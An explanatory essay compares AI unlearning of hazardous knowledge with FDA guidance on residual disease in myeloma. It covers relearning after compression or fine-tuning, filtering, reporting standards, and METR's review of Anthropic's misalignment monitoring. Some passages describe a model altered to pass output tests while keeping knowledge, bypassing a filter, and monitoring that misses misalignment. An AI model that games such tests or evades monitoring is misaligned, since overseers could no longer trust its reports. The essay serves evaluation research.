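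To prepare for compression, a developer can make the changes to the weights large enough to survive rounding. *Forgetting That Sticks* proposes a minimum size for each change and describes survival as guaranteed by construction, but that guarantee doesn't extend to whether the change removed the knowledge. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weights where small disturbances have little effect. On MUSE's news articles, this approach improved the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8% over an earlier method built to withstand compression.

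Claims that unlearning lasts need checking against the figures. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method keeps memorisation of the forgotten material low after 4-bit compression. The score for forgotten knowledge fell by 5.4 points on MUSE's books, but on the news articles it rose by nearly half, from 19.4 to 28.8.

### Models that never learned the material

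A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data. For others, they removed documents that contained terms linked to hazardous biology, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering also gives researchers a model of the same design trained on little or none of the hazardous material, which WMDP research usually lacks.

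Models can guess many WMDP answers from the options alone, so the researchers discarded questions that other models could answer this way. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options together. They then compared the filtered models with copies of the unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text.

Before any further changes, the two approaches gave similar results, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions and filtering slightly better in the harder format. After training on unrelated text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subject, more than ten times as much as the other safeguards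 could withstand. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They think good training material may be harder to obtain than computing power. The resistance therefore shows only how much work someone would still need to do to teach a filtered model the subject.

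The filtered models still did well on a set of 1,000 biology questions when the researchers gave them passages containing the answers. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist this, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied passages together. The researchers note that anyone who can supply the right passage could also read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds. A more capable model might still help that person understand or apply the passage, but these tests did not measure that.

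In another experiment, the team trained models on deliberately false biology, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. The filtered models' scores often rose instead. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models more familiar with biological language and better at guessing.

The filtered models were small and less capable than other models of their size, and they were tested for hazardous knowledge only with biology questions. A larger model might infer more from the science that remains in its training data. Filters also discard harmless material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) mentions a filter that caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Even so, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety.

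Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get the benefits of filtering without a separate model for each purpose. During training, they direct each kind of dangerous knowledge into its own small module, which the developer can later switch off. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had roughly the same effect as filtering out that material. The work is preliminary, and Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, has not used it in its production models. AE Studio, which led the work, also reports that larger models remained better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. A switched-off module is still in the weights, so a developer would have to delete it before publishing them.

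### Documents and memories outside the weights

Many models now work as agents that search for information, use software and keep notes on past conversations. A developer can remove knowledge from an agent's weights but leave it in a document or note. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in agents, points out that methods that change the weights usually assume a question-and-answer test is enough to find what remains.

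Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in the chat histories of two models and then deleted the original records. The models' summaries of those chats still contained some of the secrets. Leakage scores were 0.20 and 0.22 after the deletion, about half that after the researchers rewrote the summaries, and zero after they cleared every stored copy.

The reverse can also happen. Another team removed chosen entries from the memory of a medical question-answering system and adjusted the model's weights. Later searches of the memory found none of the deleted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the target questions correctly. Some of those answers may have come from general medical knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

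A new search tool or document collection can change what dangerous knowledge a system can give its users, even if the model's weights stay the same. A test of the model alone would not detect this. Xu and colleagues recommend retesting the whole system after events such as rebuilding a search index or reconnecting a copy of its data.

### How few studies test persistence

Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and coded nine selected works by what each had tested. To assess persistence, they checked whether each work retested an earlier target after some later change. Three did, and the reviewers counted all three retests as partial or indirect. One of these works, ToolDelete, removes a model's learned ability to use particular software tools.

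| Work | What the researchers tested | Persistence evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP and RMU | Hazardous cybersecurity questions after further training on the forgotten material | Partial |
| OpenUnlearning | Residual knowledge after relearning and 4-bit compression | Partial |
| ToolDelete | Overall ability to use deleted tools after several rounds of deletion | Partial |
| MUSE | Retained abilities after repeated requests, but not the earlier targets | None |
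| Leak@k | Repeated answers from one unchanged model | None |
| Chat-memory audit | Deletion from two kinds of memory, without later updates | None |
| Medical question-answering system | Storage, deletion and a check straight afterwards | None |
| TOFU | No retest identified | None |
| Control through retrieved documents | No retest identified | None |

ToolDelete provides only partial evidence because it reports one score for all the deleted tools. A tool removed in the first round could have come back without changing that score much. Xu and colleagues treat tests after further training or compression as "limited proxies for persistence, not observation over a deployment horizon".

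The codes record only whether a test took place, so a study gets credit even if the knowledge came back. Three in nine is not an estimate for the whole field, because the nine works are a selection and no one independently checked the coding, which involved judgement. None of the nine followed a released model through a period of real use. Deeb and Roger's retest of the RMU model comes closer in one way, since other researchers had already released that model, but it was a single experiment and did not track what users did with their copies.

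None of the nine retested a model after merging, although Xu and colleagues list merging among the changes that should prompt a retest. They also ask for benchmarks that retest earlier targets after each new request or round of maintenance and record the accumulated damage and cost.

### The case for and against follow-up

It is misleading to say that a model "relapses" if this suggests that knowledge returns with time. In all the experiments above, recovery followed a change to the weights, the information supplied or the test. The risk therefore depends on how many changes people make, and of what kind. If change i restores the knowledge with probability qᵢ, and the changes act independently, the chance that removal survives k of them is

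(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_k)

The same formula applies when many people each change their own copy. If each of 200 altered copies independently has a 1% chance of regaining the knowledge, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Real changes are not independent, so one test can cover many copies. For example, if a developer compresses a model with a common method and tests it, the test also covers everyone who compresses the same weights in the same way.

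Retesting is most justified when the model has changed since it was tested. Finding no dangerous knowledge in a 16-bit model is poor evidence about a 4-bit copy, or about the same model after further training. New tests are another reason to retest, as with the RMU model. A developer who keeps the original weights can apply a new test to them years later, just as a laboratory can sequence a stored marrow sample.

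One argument against routine retesting is that repeating an old test on unchanged weights gives almost no new information. It can reduce the uncertainty from random sampling, but the tester could have done that in the original test by asking for more answers. Another is that tests involving further training are expensive, which Deeb and Roger list as a drawback of their own tests.

A more serious objection is that a developer may be unable to act on the result. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once its weights are available for download. The leukaemia trials in which monitoring did not improve overall survival also suggest that finding a problem helps only if someone can respond to it. Still, after a late positive result, a developer could correct its claim, warn companies that run the model, or choose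 a different method for the next model.

The objection is much weaker for a hosted model, which users reach through the developer's own servers. The developer controls the weights and can test each new version before it goes into use, and withdraw it if the knowledge returns. But a hosted model can change without users noticing. The developer may compress it to save money, connect it to new tools or let customers train their own versions, and each of these changes produces a different system from the one originally tested.

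The developer of a downloadable model has to do most of the useful retesting before release. It can compress its own copies, train them further and give them relevant documents, then see whether the knowledge comes back. It can test most of the common compression methods because there are only a few, but it can test only a sample of the practically endless kinds of further training.

Retesting a model after each change fits the risk better than testing it on a schedule. Scheduled tests make sense for cancer patients because the cells may be growing at any time, and doctors can test most often when relapses are most common. Models have no comparable pattern over time, so these reasons don't justify a monthly test of unchanged weights.

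A schedule can still be useful for a system whose documents or memories change every day, because there is no single update to trigger a test. Developers can also use a schedule to check once or twice a year whether better tests have appeared. In either case, as Xu and colleagues point out, the developer also has to decide when to allow the knowledge to return. A company might, for example, let approved biologists use a document collection that it keeps from everyone else. The removal would then have failed if the model answered an ordinary user's question from those documents, but not if it gave the same answer to an approved biologist.

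## What reports of a negative result state, and what they leave out

Most people who rely on a negative result never see the test itself. A regulator reads a drug company's application, and a business that wants to build on a language model reads the developer's account of how it made the model safe. They can judge the result only if the document describes how thoroughly the testers searched and what they would have counted as a failure.

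*Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (January 2026), a draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, sets out what such a document should contain when a company uses minimal residual disease (MRD) results to seek accelerated approval. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug based on an early measurement, before it has shown that patients live longer or stay well for longer. Unlearning researchers have proposed similar rules for AI, but developers' published statements about filtering can be much less detailed.

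### A threshold and a more sensitive assay

The measurement in the draft guidance is the share of patients who reach complete response and have no detectable disease in their marrow by flow cytometry or sequencing. The FDA recommends a threshold of at least one cancer cell in 100,000, and a company should justify using a different one. The assay should generally be able to detect disease at one-tenth of the threshold.

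A test used near its detection limit can't reliably show whether a patient's level of disease is above or below a threshold. Suppose a patient has one cancer cell in 100,000. A laboratory that examines 300,000 cells will find three on average, and none in 5% of samples. If it examines three million, it will find 30 on average, with a typical random variation of about 18%, so it can estimate the level of disease as well as detect it.

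The FDA also wants companies to consider how precise the assay is at the threshold itself. The standard flow cytometry protocol has a limit of detection of two in a million, only a fifth of the threshold. But at the threshold, a sample of ten million cells contains about 100 cancer cells, enough to measure the level to within about 10%. A strict tenfold rule would exclude this test despite its precision at the threshold.

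Companies should also consider evidence on how well the assay performs, including its limit of blank, which is the highest reading a disease-free sample is likely to give. For tests of language models, the score of a model that never learned the material serves the same purpose.

### Decisions made before the results arrive

The FDA recommends that companies fix the threshold, the time of testing and the main analysis before they see the results. Otherwise, a company could compare results at nine months, at twelve months and at each patient's best result, try several thresholds for each, and report the most favourable combination. With three thresholds and three times, and a 5% chance that each combination shows a benefit that does not exist, the chance of at least one false success would be 37% if the nine results were independent. Results from the same patients are closely related, so the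 real chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

In a randomised trial, both groups should have similar testing schedules. This matters most when the company counts each patient's best result, because a patient with more tests has more chances of a negative one.

After the main analysis, the company should show whether its conclusion depends on the choices it made. The FDA suggests repeating the analysis at thresholds of one cell in 10,000 and one in a million. It also suggests counting negative results in patients who did not reach complete response and, separately, calculating the rate only among those who did. If a drug looks better at only one threshold, the evidence for it is weaker than if it looks better at all of them.

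Under the FDA's rule, patients without a test result stay in the denominator. Suppose 200 patients join a trial, and 100 test negative, 60 test positive and 40 have no result. The negative rate is 100/200, or 50%. Leaving out those 40 would give 100/160, or 62.5%. The difference matters because results don't go missing at random. Sequencing can fail when a patient has little disease, or when the sample contains too little DNA or is diluted with blood. A company may estimate the missing results for exploratory purposes, but should choose the method in advance.

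A negative result is also only a provisional basis for approval. The company generally has to confirm later that the drug helps patients, and the confirmatory trial should normally be under way before the FDA grants accelerated approval. A single randomised trial can support accelerated approval and later confirm the benefit if it continues long enough to measure progression and survival. The FDA thinks there is too little data to use MRD this way for maintenance treatment or for disease outside the marrow. It does not address the use of MRD to guide the treatment of individual patients.

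### A draft already close to practice

The guidance is not binding and does not appear to be final. FDA's web page labeled it "Not for implementation" in April 2026, and Tartaglione and colleagues still called it a draft in October.

*Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* (Craven, 2026) describes requests from several organisations. The American Association for Cancer Research asked the FDA whether the suggested testing times were examples or targets, and why its method of calculating rates differed from that in an earlier guidance. The American Society of Hematology wanted more emphasis on long-term follow-up, because trials built around MRD may miss harms that appear late. The drug company GSK asked how large an effect on MRD would be convincing in a trial without a comparison group.

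The FDA has approved a drug on this kind of evidence. On August 13, it announced accelerated approval of iberdomide, in combination with two other drugs, for myeloma patients who had already had at least one treatment (FDA, 2026). *FDA Approves Iberdomide, the First CELMoD for Relapsed/Refractory Multiple Myeloma* (Feldman, 2026) reports that 41% of patients on the new combination reached an MRD-negative complete response, compared with 21% on the comparison treatment. The trial tested for residual disease by flow cytometry, at a sensitivity of one cancer cell in 100,000 cells. Epocrates, a medical information service, describes the approval as the first in relapsed or resistant myeloma based on this measurement, and notes that the trial is still evaluating progression-free survival.

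Later confirmation is especially important here. In 2024, FDA reviewers compared only a few trials of relapsed patients, and in those trials a drug's effect on MRD did not predict its effect on progression. Doubling the share of negative results is a large effect, but it does not show how much longer patients will stay well.

### The sensitivity reached in one sample

Even current documents use different thresholds for a negative result. OncLive's *Updated NCCN Guidelines Feature Additional MRD Recommendations in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) describes treatment guidelines that a network of US cancer centres issued in September. The network prefers a sensitivity of one in a million and treats one in 100,000 as the minimum. A patient with three cancer cells in a million would be negative at the FDA's threshold but positive at the network's preferred one, so a report of a negative result needs to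 state the threshold used.

That number should come from the patient's own sample, because a small sample raises the limit of detection. A laboratory should therefore report a negative result with the sensitivity the test reached on that sample, rather than the assay's advertised sensitivity. The table applies the earlier calculation to samples in which the laboratory found no cancer cells.

| Cells examined | Highest level compatible with finding none | Negative at 1 in 100,000? | Negative at 1 in a million? |
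|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Yes | Yes |
| 400,000 | 7.5 in a million | Yes | Cannot tell |
| 200,000 | 15 in a million | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

If a report gave only the word "negative," readers could not tell these samples apart. For the smallest sample, the laboratory should report that it found no disease but examined too few cells to rule it out at either level.

### What a removal report should declare

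Xu and colleagues proposed testing a removal claim separately for each way the knowledge could come out. They also say that a report should identify the version of the model, what the developer set out to remove, how the developer changed the model and what access the testers had. The report should also show that the model had the knowledge before unlearning. Otherwise, a score near chance afterwards may mean only that there was little to remove.

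Before testing, the developer should declare the highest acceptable score for each route, the testing budget (which could be a number of questions or an amount of further training) and the times of any retests. Afterwards, the report should include the uncertainty in each score, the attacks the testers tried and the settings they used to generate answers. The table compares these proposals with the FDA's.

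| Question | FDA draft guidance | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much may remain? | At most 1 cell in 100,000, unless the company justifies another level | A maximum score for each route, which the developer chooses |
| How sensitive must the test be? | Generally ten times more sensitive than the threshold | No fixed margin, but every score needs an uncertainty estimate |
| When does testing take place? | At a time fixed in advance | At times fixed in advance, including after later changes |
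| What happens to missing tests? | They count in the denominator | They count in the denominator |
| What comes later? | A trial that measures benefit to patients | Retests of the removed knowledge |

The FDA can recommend one number because laboratories count cells and researchers have tracked outcomes in thousands of patients. AI developers have no common unit for measuring knowledge, so two of them could choose very different limits and both report a pass. Declaring the limit at least lets readers see whether it is lenient, and declaring it before testing prevents the developer from relaxing it to fit the result.

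The last row of the table also pairs two different things: a confirmatory trial measures what patients care about, whereas a retest repeats or extends the original measurement. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a confirmatory trial would be evidence that people tried to recover the knowledge after release and failed. Xu and colleagues' list does not include such evidence.

A claim about a model is different from a claim about a whole system, which may include documents, memories and other software. If a developer can't inspect part of the system, it should make what is called a boundary-limited claim, which names the part it couldn't inspect. It should not redraw the system's boundary afterwards to leave out a component that failed or that nobody tested.

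### Two coverage ratios

Xu and colleagues propose two figures that show how much of the declared list a developer has tested. Each route p has a weight w, which is larger for more important routes. Let z be 1 if the developer completed the tests for that route and 0 if not. Let b be 1 if the route passed under every declared condition and at every declared time, and 0 otherwise. Then

tested coverage = Σ(w·z) / Σw

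passed coverage = Σ(w·z·b) / Σw

where the sums run over all the routes on the list. Suppose that a developer lists ten routes with equal weights, tests six of them and finds that five pass. Tested coverage is 6/10, or 0.6, and passed coverage is 5/10, or 0.5. A developer who reported only the tests it had completed could advertise a pass rate of five out of six, or 83%. Keeping the four untested routes in the denominator prevents this, just as the FDA's rule does for patients without results.

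Neither ratio is the probability that the knowledge is gone. In the example, one route failed, so the model fails the whole evaluation under Xu and colleagues' rule, even though half of the routes passed. If all six tested routes had passed, both ratios would be 0.6, but the claim would still lack support because four routes would be untested. The ratios help a reader see what is missing, but they can't replace the list of results.

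A developer can also change the ratios without running more tests. Suppose it splits one of the five routes that pass into five, perhaps by counting each language of the same test separately. The list now has 14 routes, of which ten are tested and nine pass, so the ratios rise to 0.71 and 0.64. Weights can also lower the ratios. If one of the untested routes in the original list is further training by an attacker, and the developer gives it a weight of five, the ratios fall to 0.43 and 0.36. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose how they chose the weights, and they would compare models only if the lists and weights are the same.

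The ratios also don't account for routes missing from the list, so a developer with a short list of easy routes could score 1 on both. If the list is empty, the correct entry is "not evaluated" rather than 1, because the developer has tested nothing.

### Verdicts other than pass and fail

Someone who tests a language model needs a way to report that the test can't give an answer, as a laboratory does when its sample is too small. Yang and Yeung provide one in their certificate, which compares unlearned models with a retrained reference. They return "uncertified" when the screening test has too few comparison facts to reject any model, when the model could infer the forgotten facts from other material, or when no candidate meets the standard. In their experiments, they certified no model in 30 of the 45 settings.

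This certificate selects the best of a given group of unlearned models, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any model on its own. It also assumes that nobody built the model to fool the test. When Yang and Yeung lowered the scores of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten but left the knowledge intact, the altered model passed every test of its outputs in 12 of the 45 settings. They suggest that catching this would require relearning tests or access to the weights.

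Gulati and Wunder call a result "inconclusive" when training runs of the same method disagree, and give no verdict when the retrained reference fails their check of the test. They set their limits after some exploratory work but before the runs that counted toward a verdict. They describe the limits as engineering tolerances and do not claim that a model within them is statistically equivalent to the reference.

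They also distinguish three levels of tester access. An outsider may have only the released model's answers or prediction errors, an authorised auditor may have the model from before and after unlearning, and a third group can also inspect the weights and the changes that training would make to them. A test that needs both models may detect something an outsider cannot, so a report has to state the tester's access for readers to compare its result with others.

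A developer could use an extra verdict such as "inconclusive" to avoid publishing a failure, or could run a weak test expecting to get that verdict. The rules for reaching each verdict therefore need to be public before testing starts. After an inconclusive result, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

### Evidence that a provider can build in

In November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, proposed that unlearning should leave evidence that a company can show to a person who asked it to delete their data. They call this auditability. The company takes a text and compares how probable each token is under the original model and under the unlearned one:

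G = average of [log p(original) − log p(unlearned)]

If G is high for the deleted texts and near zero for the others, the company can show that unlearning specifically affected the requested material. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods, and none met all four of their criteria: how much the model forgot, how much other ability it kept, whether outsiders could tell what it had unlearned, and auditability.

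Their first remedy, GapWiden, trains the model until G reaches a chosen margin for the deleted texts. They used a margin of 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. This is clear evidence of a change, but a model can retain knowledge even when it is very unlikely to output the answer. The training also targets the same quantity that the company later reports, so a good score is partly a result of training for it.

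The second remedy, GapVeil, is a filter for the finished system. The original model drafts an answer, and the system calculates G and rejects the draft if G is too high. The model then writes another draft with the rejected words blocked. In tests, forgetting improved and there were fewer signs of what had been deleted. Nine of the eleven methods also preserved more of the model's other abilities.

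This design has a serious drawback for dangerous knowledge, because the original model is still running with everything it learned. Anyone who obtains its weights or bypasses the filter has access to that knowledge. The approach was designed for personal data and could help a company account for a deletion request, but it does not support a claim that the deployed system no longer contains the material.

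### What developers have written about filtering

Two developers' documents show how little a reader may learn from a statement that a company filtered its training data.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of models with downloadable weights, in 2025. It writes in the models' documentation that it filtered the training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using filters it had built for an earlier model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), a paper about the same models, adds that the developers cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

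These statements describe the model's training data. They are not strictly claims about removing knowledge from the model, but a reader could easily take them that way. Halving a dataset leaves half of it in place, and the same facts may appear elsewhere. The passages do not give the share of documents the filters removed or estimate how much hazardous material the filters missed.

OpenAI's stronger evidence comes from testing what the model can do. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, the larger model did not reach the company's thresholds for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. OpenAI then trained the model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model still fell short of "High" in both areas.

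This test is far more demanding than a set of questions, and it is sensible for a model that anyone can download, because an attacker does not care whether an ability is left over from the original training or newly learned. But a model could know a good deal of hazardous biology and still fall below the test's threshold of danger, so the result does not show how much knowledge the filters kept out. The conclusion also depends on how good the company's attack was, since someone with better training methods or material could get further.

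The second document, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), was released in November and describes a more recent model. It lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as part of the developers' safety work. Its more detailed account of the filtering mentions duplicate texts, personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, but not biology, chemistry, weapons or cyberattacks. The developers plan to add "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future filtering. These details do not support the conclusion that the filters removed dangerous knowledge, though someone who read only the short description might assume they had.

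Beam's developers also trained a separate version of the model on safety principles and then combined its behaviour with that of a more capable version. This may make Beam refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal is not evidence that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues give a much fuller account of the filtered models they trained from scratch. They defined success as having significantly less knowledge related to biological threats than an unfiltered model, but comparable general knowledge. In a second stage of filtering, a small classifier checked some of the documents that the list of terms had flagged. This stage needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The table compares the accounts of filtering and includes OpenAI's capability tests.

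| | gpt-oss | Beam | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous subject named | Biosecurity | None | Biological threats |
| Amount removed | Several biology datasets halved | No figure | 8.4% of documents in the main stage |
| Standard of comparison | OpenAI's capability thresholds | None given | The same design trained on unfiltered data |
| Attempt to bring the ability out | Further training as an attacker might do it | None given | Further training for up to 10,000 steps |

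The passages on filtering from OpenAI and Beam's developers also don't include the number of test questions, a margin of error, a detection limit or a plan to retest the model after changes. A claim that the knowledge had been removed should include these details, so their absence is a reason to read the passages as describing only the data.

The documents differ partly because O'Brien's team wanted to study filtering, while the others describe whole products. Training an unfiltered copy for comparison also requires a second full run, which is affordable for a model with 6.9 billion parameters but may not be for a much larger one. A company may also worry that a detailed description of its filters would point people towards the most dangerous material. But it could publish the share of documents removed, or the filter's error rate on a test sample, with little risk or expense.

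### Duties after release

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers what happens after a developer's first assessment. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons.

Companies that sign the chapter agree to monitor their models after release, for instance by collecting reports from users and giving independent evaluators access. They also submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They have to update it if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, which could happen after further training or when the model gains new tools. If they plan such a change, they should complete the new assessment before releasing the changed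 model. They should also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

Retesting after changes and reviewing regularly makes sense because models can regain knowledge. But the duties concern the overall level of risk, so a company could reassess that risk after compressing a model without repeating the tests behind its earlier claim that some knowledge was gone. A reader relying on that claim could not tell whether it applies to the compressed version.

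### Whether the methods would have found a problem

A developer can follow every reporting rule and still use methods that would miss what it is looking for. An outside reviewer can ask directly whether the methods have this flaw, as the evaluation group METR did in October 2026 in a published review of one section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. That section concerned misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Because it did not concern the removal of knowledge, the findings are not evidence for or against any removal claim.

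Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

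METR thus agreed with a reassuring conclusion but doubted the methods behind it. Similarly, a developer may be right that a small model can't answer hazardous questions but wrong to credit its unlearning method. The model may score near chance because it was never capable enough to answer them, and the developer could then wrongly expect the method to work on its next, more capable model.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some material private, particularly when it concerns dangerous knowledge. A reviewer who can see that material can check whether the public account is fair, which readers of the published document cannot do.
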